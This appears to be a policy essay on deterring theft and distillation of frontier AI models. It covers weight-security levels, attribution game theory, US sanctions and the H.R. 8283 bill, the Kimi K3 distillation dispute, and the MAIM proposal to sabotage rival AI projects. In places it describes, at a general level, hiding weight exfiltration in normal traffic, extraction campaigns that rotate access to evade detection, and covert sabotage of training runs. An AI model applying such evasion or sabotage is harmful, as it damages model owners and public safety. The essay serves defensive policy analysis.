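The usual scale for how well a laboratory protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. The study identified 38 methods of theft, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.) RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and estimated which attackers could carry out each method. These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, not test results.

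| Level | Attacker that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber forces |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. No independent audit seems to have confirmed this, and the companies keep most details of their security private. Reaching the top level, SL5, will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls, aims for 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take longest to arrange.

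Better security deters by denial and, as shown earlier, lowers the penalty needed to deter a thief. It can also raise the chance of detection by slowing the theft. If an owner limits the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte file takes six months instead of a few hours. But a busy commercial service sends out more data than that, so a thief can hide the copying in its normal traffic.

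If the SL3 estimate is right, denial works against criminals but not against capable states. Deterring governments then depends mostly on the threat of punishment, but the victim's courts can rarely reach their agents. The potential gain from theft is also large. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

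### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky show that when several parties could have committed the same attack, how often each of them attacks affects how much the defender suspects the others. The simple model is misleading in these cases because it treats each violator separately.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender doesn't see that decision, only a signal that represents all the defender's evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the malicious code. The signal can be a false alarm or point to the wrong party, and some attacks produce no signal. The defender then decides whom, if anyone, to punish.

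Let y be the defender's benefit from punishing the guilty party, and set the cost of hitting an innocent one at 1. If the defender believes with probability β that a suspect is guilty, punishment pays when

β > 1 − y.

With y at one quarter, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure. An attacker goes ahead if its gain, divided by the harm of being punished, is larger than the increase in its risk of punishment from attacking. The earlier condition for assurance uses the same calculation.

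The defender's belief depends on the attackers' habits as well as the evidence. Suppose A and B have equal opportunities and there are no false alarms. Let a and b be how often each attacks when it can, and let m and n be the chances that an attack by A or by B leaves a particular trace. After seeing that trace, the defender's belief that A is guilty is

β = am / (am + bn).

If A attacks more often, the same trace points more strongly to A and less strongly to B. B is then less likely to be punished for its own attacks, so it attacks more often too. A policy aimed only at the worst offender can therefore leave room for others to attack.

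An attacker can exploit this by imitating a more notorious one. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics opening ceremony, which American authorities attributed to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had used North Korean internet addresses. In their model, the parties most worth imitating are those that attack often and whose attacks are easy to recognise. China may now be such a party in AI, because American agencies have publicly accused its companies and described their methods. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three economists, opens with a theft of fighter-jet plans that seems to come from China, although others could easily have made it look that way.

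### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better detection can make matters worse if it reveals more attacks without showing clearly who committed them. Baliga and colleagues show this with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The same numbers apply to a government facing two possible thieves of model weights, A and B.

At first, the government misses a third of A's thefts, and the rest look like A's work. It also misses a third of B's thefts, while another third look like A's work and the rest look like B's. It punishes a suspect only when it is more than 75% sure who did it. It then improves its detection and detects every theft by A, but the ones it used to miss now look like B's work. The table shows what happens as each thief adjusts.

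| Stage | A steals when it can | B steals when it can | Certainty that A did it, when it looks like A | Certainty that B did it, when it looks like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 80% | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| After it, before anyone adjusts | 80% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| B adjusts | 80% | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| A adjusts | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |

The government can no longer trust evidence against B, so it stops punishing B, and B steals at every opportunity. More of the thefts that look like A's work are now B's, so the government also loses confidence in evidence against A and stops punishing A. Deterrence collapses even though the government detects more thefts than before, and it would have been better off not detecting the ambiguous ones.

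More certainty can also backfire when there is only one suspect. In another of their examples, a defender acts when it is at least 50% sure, and the attacker strikes at 25% of its opportunities. The defender then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. At the old rate of attack, an alarm without the snippet would be only 40% likely to be real, so the defender would ignore it. The attacker therefore strikes more often, and the rate settles at 33%. A hidden watermark in model weights could have the same effect if the owner can detect it only some of the time, because a rival could point to its absence as evidence of innocence.

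Other improvements always help the defender in the model. It can detect more attacks and correctly identify who committed them, or detect more of everyone's attacks while remaining equally good at telling the culprits apart. Fewer false alarms also help, because they make compliance safer and because each remaining alarm is more likely to be real, so the defender is more willing to act on it.

These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. The model also assumes that the defender benefits from punishing an attacker it knows is guilty. Baliga and colleagues thus deliberately set aside Schelling's problem of threats that nobody would want to carry out. That problem is serious for stolen weights. Their model therefore shows how uncertainty about who is guilty weakens deterrence even when the defender is willing to punish.

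### How much proof each penalty needs

Baliga and colleagues extend the model to a defender with several ways to punish. If a penalty brings the defender a benefit of y when it hits the guilty party, and costs z when it hits an innocent one, it is worth using only when

β > 1 − y/z.

Suppose sanctions bring a benefit of 1 whether or not the target is guilty, but do harm of 2 if the target is innocent. For sabotage, the benefit is 2 and the harm is 20. Sanctions are then justified if the defender is at least 50% sure of the culprit, while sabotage requires 90%. These illustrative values show why a government might reasonably sanction a company on evidence that would not justify sabotaging it. However, having a milder option can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may choose it over a harsher penalty they would otherwise have used, and attackers can anticipate this.

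American law sets different standards for prosecution and for sanctions. The table's example of a sanction is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

| Response | Who has to be convinced | Proof needed | Use of secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A unanimous jury | A named defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Difficult, because the defence must be able to answer it |
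| Entity List | Officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Officials can rely on it without publishing it |
| Covert retaliation | A leader and a few advisers | No fixed standard | Unrestricted |

A conviction needs the strongest proof, but a jury can find that an engineer stole files without deciding the most important question, which is whether a foreign government asked for them. Governments can sanction a company that benefited from the theft even if nobody can identify the thief. Covert retaliation has the lowest formal barrier and could do the most damage if it hits the wrong target. International law allows countermeasures only against the state responsible, so a government that targets the wrong state breaks the law itself.

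Acting too early risks targeting the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department found that hackers had broken into military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

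Waiting for certainty can also weaken deterrence. In the early 2000s, hackers stole army helicopter specifications and air force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a breach later named Titan Rain. The breach was traced to internet addresses in China. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the United States did not retaliate because it was difficult to establish who was responsible. A state considering stealing weights could take this as evidence that a deniable theft goes unpunished.

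Some countermeasures need very little proof because each use does little harm. The September 2026 advisory on distillation suggests that AI companies should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. A company might accept that for a few accounts, but the total harm grows with the number of false alarms.

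### Proof that an enforcer cannot publish

With distillation, much of the evidence is in the victim's own records. A company can publish the number of accounts and the pattern of their requests without exposing a spy, although doing so may teach copiers how to avoid detection. But once stolen weights leave the owner's network, proving who has them may require an informant inside the rival laboratory, an intercepted conversation or secret access to the rival's computers. If the enforcer publishes that evidence, the rival can arrest the informant or close the gap in its security, and the enforcer loses its means of detecting the next theft.

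The enforcer may therefore be sure enough to act but unable to convince anyone else. If it imposes sanctions, allies may decline to join them and the accused government can deny everything. If it retaliates covertly, the thief may not realise the damage was punishment, and other potential thieves will probably never hear of it. The enforcer can show its evidence privately to allies, or tell the thief what it knows without revealing how it found out, but the thief then learns that it has a leak and can look for it.

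Outsiders also find it hard to interpret a cautious accusation. In the September advisory, the American agencies were specific about the companies' techniques but wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies may have had little evidence about Beijing's role, or good evidence that they wanted to protect. A government deciding whether to steal weights has to guess which is true, and p in the model represents that guess.

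## Sanctions and prosecution: the threats made in 2026

In 2026 the United States threatened to punish Chinese developers for copying American AI models. American law already provided for four main penalties, each with its own decision-maker and standard of proof.

| Penalty | Who decides | What they must conclude | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for economic espionage | Federal prosecutors, then a jury | A named person stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Up to 15 years in prison for each count |
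| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The president, through the State and Treasury departments | A foreign party knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a major theft of trade secrets that threatens US security or the economy | Several penalties from a menu, such as frozen assets and lost access to American loans |
| Entity List | A committee of officials from several departments | There is reasonable cause to see a risk to US security or foreign policy | American goods, software and technology |
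| Blocking sanctions | The president, usually through the Treasury | The target's conduct falls under a declared national emergency | All property within American reach, and all business with Americans |

### Using the existing penalties

Prosecution works when the authorities can arrest the thief. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was living in California when the FBI arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had started copying files in May 2022, so almost four years passed before the verdict. By then, much of what he took would have lost its value to a competitor, and the verdict did nothing to anyone in China who might have used it.

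The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, applies to people abroad. It requires the president to report offenders to Congress each year. Unless he grants a waiver, he must also sanction them, imposing at least five of the Act's listed penalties if the offender is a company. The government first used the Act in February 2026 against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen by an insider at an American defence contractor. An American court dealt with the insider, and the government sanctioned the buyer. A theft of weights by an employee could well end the same way. But the three-year delay before the Act's first use suggests that compulsory sanctions can still be unlikely, because the president's duty begins only when he decides that someone qualifies.

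The Act protects trade secrets, which makes it harder to apply to distillation. Developers sell their models' answers to almost anyone who opens an account, so they would struggle to call those answers secret. They have a better case for the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which some of them hide from customers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract such reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

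The Entity List requires the least proof of the four. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other firms because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips or would divert them. The rule contains no finding that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Officials can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a company that reforms may still stay on the list.

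A supplier needs a licence to sell a listed company anything covered by American export rules, and officials refuse by default. Listing may do a Chinese AI laboratory only modest extra harm, since the rules already bar it from buying the best American chips. The effect on Megaspeed is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, argued that the listing would barely affect its supply of Nvidia processors. Commerce had left out Footnote 4, a label that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the listing still matters because officials will probably refuse licences they might otherwise have granted.

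Blocking sanctions would do far more damage. They freeze whatever the target owns within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it, and foreign banks tend to avoid it too. A 2015 executive order already permits such sanctions against people who steal trade secrets by hacking. But the sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American firms that build products on Chinese models with freely downloadable weights. A laboratory with many American users may therefore doubt that Washington would impose them.

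### The April memorandum and the bill in Congress

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them. On punishment, he committed the administration only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

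This was incomplete as a deterrent threat because it did not specify a penalty or what would trigger one. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, so the companies could at least tell that the US government was watching them.

Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It would create a new category, similar to an offence, called a "model extraction attack". As introduced, the bill defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid training on the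 model's answers. Any one of these is enough, so an American company could widen the category by rewriting its terms of service.

Officials could infer the copier's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, the use of coordinated accounts and how closely the activity matched a rival model's development schedule. This makes it easier to reach a finding against a real copier, but it could also catch a heavy user with an innocent purpose. The bill tries to limit that risk by excluding any training that the model's owner permits.

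Despite its title, the bill is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Its definition refers to querying a model, but a hacker can copy the weights from a server without querying the model. The definition also requires the aim of building or improving another model, whereas a thief might run the stolen one. Existing law covers that kind of theft, so the bill would mainly give distillation a legal definition and a penalty.

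Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of state would have to identify the attackers, the brokers who sell them fraudulent accounts and any government agencies that help them. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which could shame the companies on it even if no sanctions followed. Within 210 days, the committee in charge of the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add companies that had carried out or assisted attacks after the first assessment, along with any affiliates of which they own at least half.

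Under these dates, if the assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover only about a month of conduct. A company that stopped before that month would escape the vote, though the president could still freeze its assets for earlier attacks. This is close to a partial amnesty, and it gives copiers a reason to stop, which a penalty only for past conduct would not.

The president can choose whether to freeze assets, and Just Security argues that this discretion makes the power stronger. A president can bargain by delaying sanctions, attaching conditions to them or trading them for concessions, which an automatic trigger would prevent. But a Chinese laboratory may then expect its government to avert sanctions by offering concessions on trade or some other matter, and carry on copying in the meantime.

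The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that "very few additional people and entities" would be affected. It put the administrative cost of sharing information about threats and preparing reports at $35 million up to 2031. The first estimate doesn't measure deterrence, because an effective threat would also lead to few penalties.

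The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Huizenga later proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). H.R. 8283 appears not to have become law by early December, and it was uncertain whether the final defence package would include it. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to include three other measures, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but those restrict chips and chipmaking equipment. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. Even if it passed in the last days of December, the first vote on the Entity List might not come until the end of July 2027.

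Another bipartisan proposal would have NIST, the federal standards agency, produce guidance on resisting distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). This is deterrence by denial, and it does not require anyone to decide whether to punish China.

### The Kimi K3 case

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026, and its performance alarmed American competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".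 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

The two accusations fall under different rules. Sending GB300s to a Chinese company without a licence breaks American export law, whatever the company does with them. Distillation may break only a contract with Anthropic, and Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate. If the United States had sanctioned Moonshot, other laboratories would have wanted to know which conduct it was punishing.

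China warned that it would retaliate against sanctions. The United States kept up the pressure in September, when its agencies' joint advisory named Moonshot. Anthropic said the same month that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, up from the 16 million it reported in February. The rise doesn't prove that copying increased, because the two counts may cover different periods and companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying. But the counts offer no evidence that the April memorandum had reduced it.

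Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI. On 15 October the newsletter *China Tech Bite* noted that the United States had still taken no Entity List action against Moonshot.

By early December, more than four months after the threat, it still did not seem to have done so. The seven companies added in November 2026 were the first since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg, and Moonshot was not among them. Reuters and VOA described Moonshot's troubles in some detail in late November and early December, but neither mentioned sanctions against it.

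But another measure did affect Moonshot. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, in force from 19 November, that restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent in data centres outside the United States. Until then, a Chinese developer could use restricted Nvidia chips by renting time on machines in another country. Operators now need a licence to provide more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, and officials will judge each request separately.

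At full rated speed, 750 H100s would take about seven weeks to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and more than four years to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore allows useful work but rules out the largest training runs unless the US government agrees to them.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and has been looking for capacity in Europe.

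The rule is better understood as denial than as the promised penalty, since it makes large models harder to train whoever is training them. It imposes a large burden, but it covers companies because they have their headquarters in China or another restricted country, so a Chinese developer that never distilled anything loses the same access as one that did. If honest and dishonest companies suffer equally, the rule gives neither a reason not to copy. In the earlier model, r, the chance of punishment despite compliance, has risen to match the chance of punishment for a violation.

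### How much of K3 came from distillation

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly true, because a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on a rival's answers.

The timing limits what Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 dates from June, about five weeks before K3's release. If Moonshot first got access then, it could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training but hardly in pretraining, the long initial stage that builds a model's basic abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that efforts to stop distillation mainly affect the later stages and the smaller releases between flagships.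 He expects limits on remote computing to matter more for the large pretraining runs.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that some developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. One of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.AI (also called Zhipu), another Beijing developer, had missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. But the sources are anonymous, the chip rule was taking effect at the same time, and a delay doesn't show what share of a model's ability came from copying. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

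The penalty needed to deter distillation depends on how much a company gains from it, which is uncertain. Being placed on the Entity List might outweigh a few months saved on a minor release, but a company that needs distillation to stay close to the frontier gains far more, so deterring it would take a much larger penalty. The assessment required by H.R. 8283 would have to cover this question, but any findings would come long after the threats were made.

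### What the missing penalty shows

Moonshot seems not to have been deterred. A source told Reuters that as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, the company began to distil from Google's and Meta's. If so, it kept doing what the treasury secretary had threatened to punish. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the account fits the simple model of deterrence, since a company that sees no one penalised has little reason to give up something useful.

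It's less clear that the American threat was a bluff. Officials may still have been gathering evidence or arguing about the penalty, or they may have been holding sanctions back to use in negotiations. The Entity List had also gone thirteen months without an addition during a trade truce with China, which suggests that Washington was avoiding new listings in general rather than sparing Moonshot in particular.

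The sooner a serious government would have acted, the more a delay should lower a rival's estimate that the threat is serious. As an illustration, suppose Moonshot thought in July that there was a 50% chance the threat was serious, and that a bluffing government would never act. If a serious government had a 40% chance of acting by December, the lack of any penalty by then should lower Moonshot's estimate to about 38%. If that chance was 90%, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Sanctions often take many months, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, but each further month of inaction will lower the estimate again.

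Other American actions sent mixed signals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records, released by a House committee chairman, which show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. Of these, 75,000 were for Alibaba, which the American agencies and Anthropic later accused of distillation. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell to China. Even so, a Chinese company reading those records could reasonably conclude that the government threatening its industry was also arranging to supply it.

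The failure to sanction Moonshot is also a poor guide to what would happen after a theft of weights. Distillation involves millions of small exchanges, none of which alone forces a government to respond. A proven theft of a frontier model would be a crime and probably a political shock, so the pressure to act would be stronger. But the evidence might come from spies, and the suspect might be the Chinese state itself, which would make punishment riskier.

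### Penalties and the talks with China

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, has argued that detecting distillation changes little unless penalties follow. In the model's notation, raising p achieves little while q is close to zero. A company that loses its accounts can open new ones through a reseller for much less than the answers are worth. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that the government begin with the Entity List and escalate if the copying continues.

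The argument holds for deterrence by punishment, but detection also helps developers block copiers directly. If Reuters' sources are right, safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have already delayed Chinese models without any sanctions. However, Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta shows that copiers can switch to whichever capable model is least well guarded. American laboratories could make this harder by sharing information about suspicious accounts, but Just Security notes that uncertainty about competition law has held them back. Clearer legal guidance might therefore reduce copying more in the short term than another threat of punishment.

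Opponents of sanctions fear that if Washington freezes the assets of a leading Chinese laboratory, Beijing could suspend the new talks on AI safety. The two governments would then find it harder to manage an accident or negotiate limits on training. These opponents can accept that Moonshot copied Fable and still argue that copying does less harm than losing contact with the only other country that has comparable AI companies.

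Events in November give this argument only limited support. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI, at least by the American account, in the same month that Washington restricted overseas computing and put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Some economic pressure evidently did not stop the talks, but both measures concerned chips, an old dispute. Sanctions that publicly accused China's best-known laboratories of theft might well provoke a stronger reaction.

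China can also retaliate. Besides its warnings over Moonshot, it drafted new controls on technology exports in October. The controls may be part of the same dispute, though no public evidence clearly ties them to K3. Either way, the prospect of retaliation makes US threats less credible, because Washington has to weigh what China might withhold against the benefit of punishing one company.

As a compromise, Washington could make the threat of sanctions part of its talks with Beijing. Chinese officials have said they are open to acting against distillation that involves the theft of intellectual property. Washington could offer to withhold sanctions if Beijing closed down the resellers and American companies' records then showed a fall in copying. This would use the discretion that Just Security values and give the laboratories the assurance that the November rule lacks. It would work only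 if Beijing believed that sanctions would follow a refusal.

### If the enforcer plans to steal too

American officials describe copying AI models as theft, and sometimes as a violation of rules that every country should respect. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal the technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI) if China develops it first.

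The United States could try to reconcile the two positions with a distinction it has drawn for years. It accepts that governments spy on each other for national security, but objects when they steal secrets to help their own companies. Presidents Obama and Xi endorsed a version of this distinction in 2015, when they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

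Frontier weights can fall on both sides of that line, because the same file can run a company's products and help a military plan operations. Any government that steals it can therefore claim a security purpose. If the United States reserves the right to take China's best model because the stakes are so high, China can use the same justification to take Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and the norm would then forbid theft only when the stakes are low.

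The United States could still punish thieves without a shared norm, since sanctions need only American law and a willingness to use them. But it would find it harder to persuade allies to join in, or to present sanctions as enforcing a rule and not just as a move against a competitor. China would also have less reason to restrain its own spies in return for American promises. If China expects the United States to try to steal its best model regardless, it would give something up by holding back without protecting its own laboratories.

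## Threats to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project

Sanctions are a weak threat to a government that thinks its survival depends on the AI race. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses that case with a threat by rivals to disable the AI project before it is finished. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being struck first.

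### The MAIM proposal

The argument starts from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it may invent new weapons faster than anyone can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its enemies but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a strategic monopoly, in which it would not have to fear even those. If the rival loses control, the AI system itself endangers the rival's own population as much as everyone else's. Evidence that the rival's engineers are competent is therefore little comfort, because competent engineers make loss of control less likely but dominance by the rival more likely.

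Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state threatened by a rival's AI project to escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. It might then turn to covert sabotage and, if that failed, to physical attacks on data centres. Escalating gradually is meant to give the rival a chance to back down before any physical attack.

Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. States would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They would build AI data centres far from cities to reduce deaths from an attack. They would also let each other see some of what happens inside, which would make a false rumour less likely to trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

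That advice conflicts with the case for better security against theft, because a laboratory that could keep out the most capable state hackers would also be much harder for a rival to watch or sabotage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence ("ASI") should not want American laboratories to reach the top security level, partly because a rival that can still use cyberattacks has less need to use missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep weights away from terrorists. Both aims can be met only if laboratories can stop criminals while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, which is roughly their current position according to the SL3 estimate.

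It is also unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the proposal for blurring the two. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* both predicts that MAIM will become the default and urges the United States to make its threat clear. If states would sabotage a dangerous project anyway, saying so only informs the rival, as when the shopkeeper in Schelling's example announces that he will match a price cut he would have matched anyway. If they would otherwise hesitate, the declaration puts their reputation at stake and may push them into an attack they would not have chosen.

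### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when retaliation can no longer save its cities, whereas under MAIM it would act while the harm can still be avoided. MAIM is therefore a form of deterrence by denial. As with any threat to interrupt a training run, the enforcer still has something to gain by acting, which makes the threat easier to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage may deter a state from bidding for dominance even if that state could never prove who was responsible.

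The advantage lasts only until the project succeeds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he and two RAND colleagues had raised earlier, that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. Nobody knows when a state will reach that point, so a cautious enforcer has a reason to attack early. If it waits too long, it may be publicly committed to an attack that can no longer succeed.

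Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. The Cold War balance held because each side had weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM requires each side's AI projects to be vulnerable to a first strike. If a state could cripple its rival's project and keep its own running, it would gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. They base their argument on features of AI, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to stop a weapon from being built. They also hope only for a delay of some years while states set up something more stable, which is less than MAD has delivered. Their reply answers the charge of a false analogy but does not remove the incentive to strike first.

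Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotaging or attacking a rival's AI project pre-emption. Pre-emption usually means striking an enemy who is about to strike, whereas a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotaging a training run is closer to prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would itself be an imminent threat to survival, and that pursuing dominance through it can count as an act of war. They quote the earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as calling the threat "unilateral and coercive", and say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials come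 to understand the danger. Until it does, a state that carried out such an attack would probably have little international support.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War is costly, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

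Suppose, for example, that two states dispute something that yields 100 a year for ten years. The winner of a war takes the entire yield for the remaining years, and each side loses 100 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning today, war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to either of them. Sharing the yield equally would give each 500, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose that one state's chance of winning a war will drop to 10% next year. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to it, so it would not fight, and the stronger state could take everything from the second year on. The stronger state can offer the whole of the first year's yield, worth 100, but it cannot commit itself to sharing later. The weakening state expects 400 from attacking now and 100 from waiting, so it attacks, even if its rival sincerely intends to share.

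If the chance drops only to 45%, the weakening state can expect 100 in the first year and can demand 0.45 × 900 − 100 = 305 afterwards. Waiting is therefore worth 405, slightly more than attacking. On the same assumptions, a fall of five points every year never makes an attack worthwhile, although the state ends up even weaker than in the first case. War occurs in the example when power shifts too fast relative to what the rising state can hand over in the meantime.

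### How well AI fits the model

Much of the disagreement over MAIM is about that speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He thinks many of its benefits will take years to arrive because people will still have to test discoveries and build factories. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that a state with artificial general intelligence would not automatically dominate, since it would first have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. Hendrycks and Khoja think that once AI systems do AI research without human direction, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming one. In the example, the fall to 45% is closer to Mazarr's view, and the fall to 10% is closer to that of Hendrycks and Khoja.

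MAIM also requires AI progress to be neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney points out that if it is too fast, rivals won't notice in time to act, and if it is too slow, nobody gains a decisive advantage worth attacking over. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably avoid both problems.

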